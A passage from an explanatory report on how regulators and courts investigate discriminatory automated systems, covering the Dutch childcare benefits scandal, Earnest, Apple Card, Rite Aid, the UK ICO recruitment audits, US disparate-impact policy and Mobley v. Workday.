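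A regulator also needs people who can understand the answers it gets. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendment gives the Office more systems to supervise and requires it to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. A regulator with few specialists may reasonably decide not to demand a model's weights, because it would have nobody to analyse them.

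The evidence regulators collect may not help the people who were harmed. Authorities must protect trade secrets, and the AI Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only to enforce the AI Act, so a rejected applicant who sues an employer might never see the evidence. But the AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, with the company's name and any penalty, which would at least tell the applicant that a problem existed.

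Regulators also have more trouble getting information from developers based abroad. The AI Office's inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, while most frontier developers keep their main offices and many of their computers in the United States. The Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU who must answer requests, though some open-source models are exempt. The Commission can also threaten a developer's European sales, but this works poorly on a company with no European customers. Clearview AI, an American face-search company, disputed the ICO's authority over it for more than three years before a UK appeal tribunal ruled in the ICO's favour in October 2025.

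If a developer has already published a model's weights, a regulator can download and test the model without asking. But the weights do not include the training data or the developer's internal tests, and the AI Act waives much of the technical documentation for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The developer has no logs from copies that run on other people's computers. The Commission could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but that would not delete existing copies. If 50 vendors had built the model into their hiring tools, national authorities would have to investigate the vendors one by one.

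## What have investigations of discriminatory systems found and changed?

Investigators of discriminatory systems have obtained evidence that applicants and customers could not get themselves, but usually many years late. The table covers five of the best-documented inquiries. In three of them, at least eight years passed between the system's first use and the official outcome, and the organisation had dropped the disputed practice by then.

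| Case | First use | What raised suspicion | When the disputed practice ended | Official outcome | Time from first use to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | Parents' complaints and press reports | October 2018 (nationality in the risk score) | Fine, December 2021 | About 8 years |
| Earnest, student lender | 2014 | Not stated in the settlement | September 2017 (college default rates); June 2023 (green-card rule) | Settlement, July 2025 | About 11 years |
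| Apple Card | August 2019 | Customers' tweets, November 2019 | No unlawful discrimination found | Report, March 2021 | 19 months |
| Rite Aid, pharmacy chain | 2012 | Press report, July 2020 | 2020 | Settlement, December 2023 | About 11 years |
| UK recruitment tools | Varied, not published | The regulator chose the sector itself | Changes followed the audits | Report, November 2024 | Unknown |

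### Organisations that built their own systems

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model to score the risk of childcare benefit applications, with whether the applicant was Dutch as one of the inputs. Staff manually checked the riskiest applications, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they did not learn why an application had scored badly.

In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the Dutch tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families. After press reports that officials were singling out parents with a second nationality, the Dutch Data Protection Authority opened an inquiry in 2019 and demanded the tax authority's records. Its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), concluded that the tax authority had broken the law. It had kept the second nationality of about 1.4 million people, which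 it should have deleted in 2014, and had used nationality both in its risk model and to search for organised fraud. In one case, officials suspected up to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality of fraud and pulled up the details of more than 6,000 Ghanaian applicants.

The regulator called this discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The model was only part of the scandal. Officials also reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, and treated groups of parents as fraudsters because officials suspected the childcare agency those parents used. Removing nationality from the model did not help families already in debt. In December 2020 the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. The regulator's fine would have covered that minimum payment for about 92 of the tens of thousands of parents. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

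Earnest, an American student lender, also built the models it used. The Massachusetts attorney general investigated it under the state's consumer-protection law. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies, and the settlement.

When Earnest launched its refinancing loans in 2015, it scored applicants using variables and weights chosen by its staff. One variable was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's borrowers default on their loans. An applicant who had never missed a payment could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, both in approvals and in loan terms. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, without considering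 their ability to repay.

Human judgement affected the results too. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model with no written policy on when to do so, and could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. In 2019 Earnest began lending to current students. The attorney general alleged that it designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Any bias in those decisions could therefore carry over to the new loans.

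Rejected applicants had little chance of working this out, because staff had to choose the reasons for a rejection from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the model used. If the true reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest's policy also required someone to certify each new lending criterion as fair, but its compliance officer never received a certificate. According to the attorney general, the company never tested its models for disparate impact.

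### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar gap with his wife. The bank raised both women's limits within days.

The New York State Department of Financial Services tested the accusation by reviewing several thousand pages of records, interviewing people who had complained, and obtaining data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). It used regression analysis, a statistical method, to compare men and women with equivalent credit characteristics. Their outcomes were similar, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise.

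The couples had shared their finances but not their credit histories. In some cases only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one. The bank could explain each decision to the regulator but had not explained them to the customers.

A result like this depends on which characteristics the investigator treats as legitimate. Suppose a lender offers $10,000 to anyone with a credit score above 750 and $2,000 to everyone else. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are above 750, the average limits are:

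men: 0.60 × $10,000 + 0.40 × $2,000 = $6,800

women: 0.40 × $10,000 + 0.60 × $2,000 = $5,200

An analysis that compares people with the same credit score finds no gap between men and women. That may be the right answer if the score is a good measure of who will repay, but it does not explain why fewer women have high scores. The regulator acknowledged that unequal access to credit remained a systemic problem, and said that credit scoring and lending discrimination laws needed strengthening and modernizing.

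The inquiry was still useful. It ended 16 months after the first tweets, much faster than the other cases, because the regulator already supervised the bank and had a unit that regularly analyses lending data. It also cleared the bank of an accusation that outsiders could neither prove nor disprove. The bank dropped a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal against their credit terms, and started a programme with Apple to help rejected applicants qualify.

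### Rite Aid and its vendors

Rite Aid used face recognition to alert staff when a customer resembled someone it suspected of an earlier crime in one of its stores. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of the customers' families. Some alerts matched customers to people Rite Aid had added to its database because of incidents thousands of miles away.

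False matches were more likely in stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was White. Rite Aid had also placed the technology disproportionately in Black, Asian and Latino areas, according to the FTC complaint, which the law firm Perkins Coie quotes. These two effects multiply, so if people in one area are twice as likely to shop in a store that uses it, and each visit is twice as likely to produce a false match, their risk is four times as high.

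Rite Aid bought the software from two vendors and, according to the FTC, did not ask either one how thoroughly it had been tested for accuracy. In its advice to other businesses, the FTC said Rite Aid also failed to track false matches or keep accurate records of what happened after an alert. Without those records, it would be very hard to find the people staff had wrongly accused, let alone compensate them.

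Rite Aid disputes the allegations. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, it said the programme was a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended before the FTC began to investigate. The FTC says it covered hundreds of stores. Reuters journalists had exposed the programme in July 2020, so publicity probably did more than the FTC to end it.

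The settlement bound Rite Aid but not its two vendors. Both could keep selling face recognition to other shops, whose customers would not be notified of the case.

In December 2024 the FTC acted against a developer, IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software. It accused the company of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. IntelliVision had said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The settlement bars the company from making such claims without proper tests. It does not require the software to be fair, and the FTC could not bring the same kind of case against a developer that made no claims about bias.

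### The UK audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited developers of tools that find, score and select job applicants. The developers had agreed to take part, and the audits did not depend on an applicant first suspecting a problem. Auditors read design documents and interviewed technical staff.

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reported that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One supplier launched its tool without formally testing its accuracy, relying on it being "at least better than random". Many suppliers tested for bias, often with the American four-fifths rule, but several had guessed applicants' ethnicity and gender from their names or applications. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias effectively.

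Inaccurate labels are a problem because they tend to hide a disparity. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, so the true impact ratio is 0.67. If a quarter of the people whom the supplier labels White are Black, and a quarter of those it labels Black are White, the supplier will measure:

rate for people labelled White = 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

rate for people labelled Black = 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%

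impact ratio = 45 ÷ 55 = 0.82

The tool now passes the four-fifths rule, although its decisions have not changed. This result assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to whom the tool recommends.

The ICO made 296 recommendations. The suppliers accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Most suppliers trained a single model for all their customers, so one correction could benefit applicants to many employers, an effect no other inquiry in the table could have had.

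It is less clear how much the suppliers changed. In its announcement, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies had implemented its recommendations. In the full report, it said only that it had gone back to certain companies with significant outstanding problems and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards" implementing the recommendations. The ICO named none of the suppliers and published no selection rates from before and after the changes, so outsiders cannot check whether any tool became fairer.

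The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers that buy recruitment software. It concludes that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that they needed more safeguards than they appeared to have. The ICO stresses that this work was neither an audit nor an investigation. It called on employers to monitor better for bias but did not order any to do so.

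### Which remedies stop a system from spreading?

A fine punishes past conduct and may deter others, but the system can stay in use unless the regulator also orders a change. The Dutch fine was a weak deterrent because a public body paid it with public money. Earnest's $2.5 million payment went to Massachusetts. The attorney general may use some of it for consumers, but the settlement does not guarantee payment to any rejected applicant.

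A ban on use works quickly and is easy to understand. Rite Aid may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years, and after that it would have to test any such system and abandon any whose risks it could not control. But a ban on one company does not affect the vendor's other customers. It also came too late to protect Rite Aid's shoppers, because the company had stopped using face recognition three years earlier.

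Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a model as well as the data behind it. Deleting only the data would let the company keep most of the benefit, because a trained model works without the original examples. Rite Aid had to delete its images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. This could cover software that a vendor had improved using the store's photographs, but it would not cover software the vendor had trained on other pictures, even if that software caused the false matches.

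Required testing is more likely to prevent future problems. Earnest must test its lending models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of every model, including its training data, settings, dates of use and test results, and keep records of each decision for four years. The attorney general can demand raw data on Massachusetts customers to check compliance. These duties fill many of the gaps that frustrated auditors in New York City.

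The settlement also bans college default rates and college rankings from all of Earnest's current and future models. Since a lender is unlikely to build a separate model for one state, Massachusetts may in effect have changed the rules for applicants across the country. But the settlement covers only Earnest. Another lender could use the same variables until somebody investigates it, although Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell said the settlement would put lenders on notice (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

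Compensation does the most for people already harmed, and it requires good records. The Dutch state could identify its victims because it had files on them, but it has taken years to assess their claims. An applicant who never learned the real reason for a rejection may not know they have a claim.

### How a change of policy can idle a power

Regulators can stop using legal powers they still hold. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability, and to review pending cases and past settlements that rely on it. The order covers lending and housing as well as jobs.

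Agencies acted on it within months. The EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed rules that had barred federally funded organisations from using policies with discriminatory effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the laws Massachusetts relied on against Earnest. In 2026 the Justice Department issued its opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines, and the EEOC decided to rescind them.

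The EEOC can still pursue intentional discrimination through software. In 2023 it obtained $365,000 for more than 200 applicants to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. The EEOC had alleged that the company programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. It would be much harder to prove intent behind a variable like the college default rate than behind an explicit age cutoff.

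Supporters of the order argue that disparate-impact law pushes employers to discriminate to avoid being sued. They can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a lawsuit over how few Black candidates would have been promoted. The court held that this discriminated against the White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed. The order says that disparate-impact liability all but requires employers to consider race and engage in racial balancing, and that this conflicts with the Constitution and with hiring on merit.

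Critics reply that the law does not demand equal results, because an employer can justify a disparity. They also point out that a president cannot repeal a rule that Congress wrote into Title VII, and that investigators who look for intent will miss most discrimination by software.

The supporters' argument is strongest against a vendor that adjusts its model until the results for each racial group match, since the vendor is then using race to design the model. Massachusetts asked Earnest to test its models and drop two variables for everyone. The argument is much weaker there, because neither step requires the lender to treat two applicants differently because of their race.

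States can partly replace federal enforcement. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the Earnest settlement as the latest state action after the federal government scaled back its own enforcement. But each state chooses its own priorities, and an applicant in a state with an inactive attorney general may have to sue.

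### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The EEOC had closed his complaint in 2022, leaving him to sue. It later supported him in court, citing its guidance on AI and disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency has since deleted that guidance. No regulator has brought its own case against Workday over these tools.

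Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can still be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it the job of screening out applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. The ruling gives applicants a way to sue a developer instead of suing hundreds of employers separately.

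A lawsuit also lets applicants demand documents, data and testimony from the vendor, which they otherwise have no power to do. They can make these demands in discovery, the stage at which each side must disclose relevant evidence. In 2025 Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features. A Workday witness testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

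Those figures help to put Mobley's experience in context. There were about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each application had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 100 applications without an offer would be:

(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,700

A long run of rejections is rare, but it can happen without discrimination because some jobs attract thousands of applicants, some people apply for jobs they are unlikely to get, and millions of people use Workday's software. Such a run is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of discrimination. The figures also cover all applications through Workday, whether or not an AI feature had scored them.

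In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, citing two appeals courts that agree, HR Dive reported. Lin rejected this argument. In June she also let the claims under California law proceed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

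At the end of 2026, the parties are disputing whether the applicants can sue together. On 14 September the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says that, for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that any of these features assessed them.

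These are serious objections, because a feature that was off cannot have rejected anyone. Workday also argues that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the features and nearly 500 that did not. This is less persuasive, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A proper comparison would include all applicants and test whether the gap in outcomes between groups was wider at employers that had switched the features on.

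Nobody has made that comparison for age. Workday says that the data it handed over does not include applicants' ages, that the applicants' expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused the disparities. The age claim, which 15,000 people have joined, still lacks the basic figures of a bias audit after nearly four years of litigation. The absence of birth dates does not show that a tool treats older people fairly. The applicants may have to get the ages from employers, or estimate them from graduation dates and risk the same labelling errors that the ICO found in Britain.

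In January 2026 two job seekers sued the vendor Eightfold, arguing that its scores of job applicants are consumer reports under the law that governs credit checks. If they win, applicants could see their scores and dispute mistakes without first proving discrimination.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lin is due to hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the applicants' claims can be handled as a group. If she decides they can't, Mobley and the other named applicants could continue with their own claims, but thousands of others would have to decide whether bringing their own case was worth the cost.
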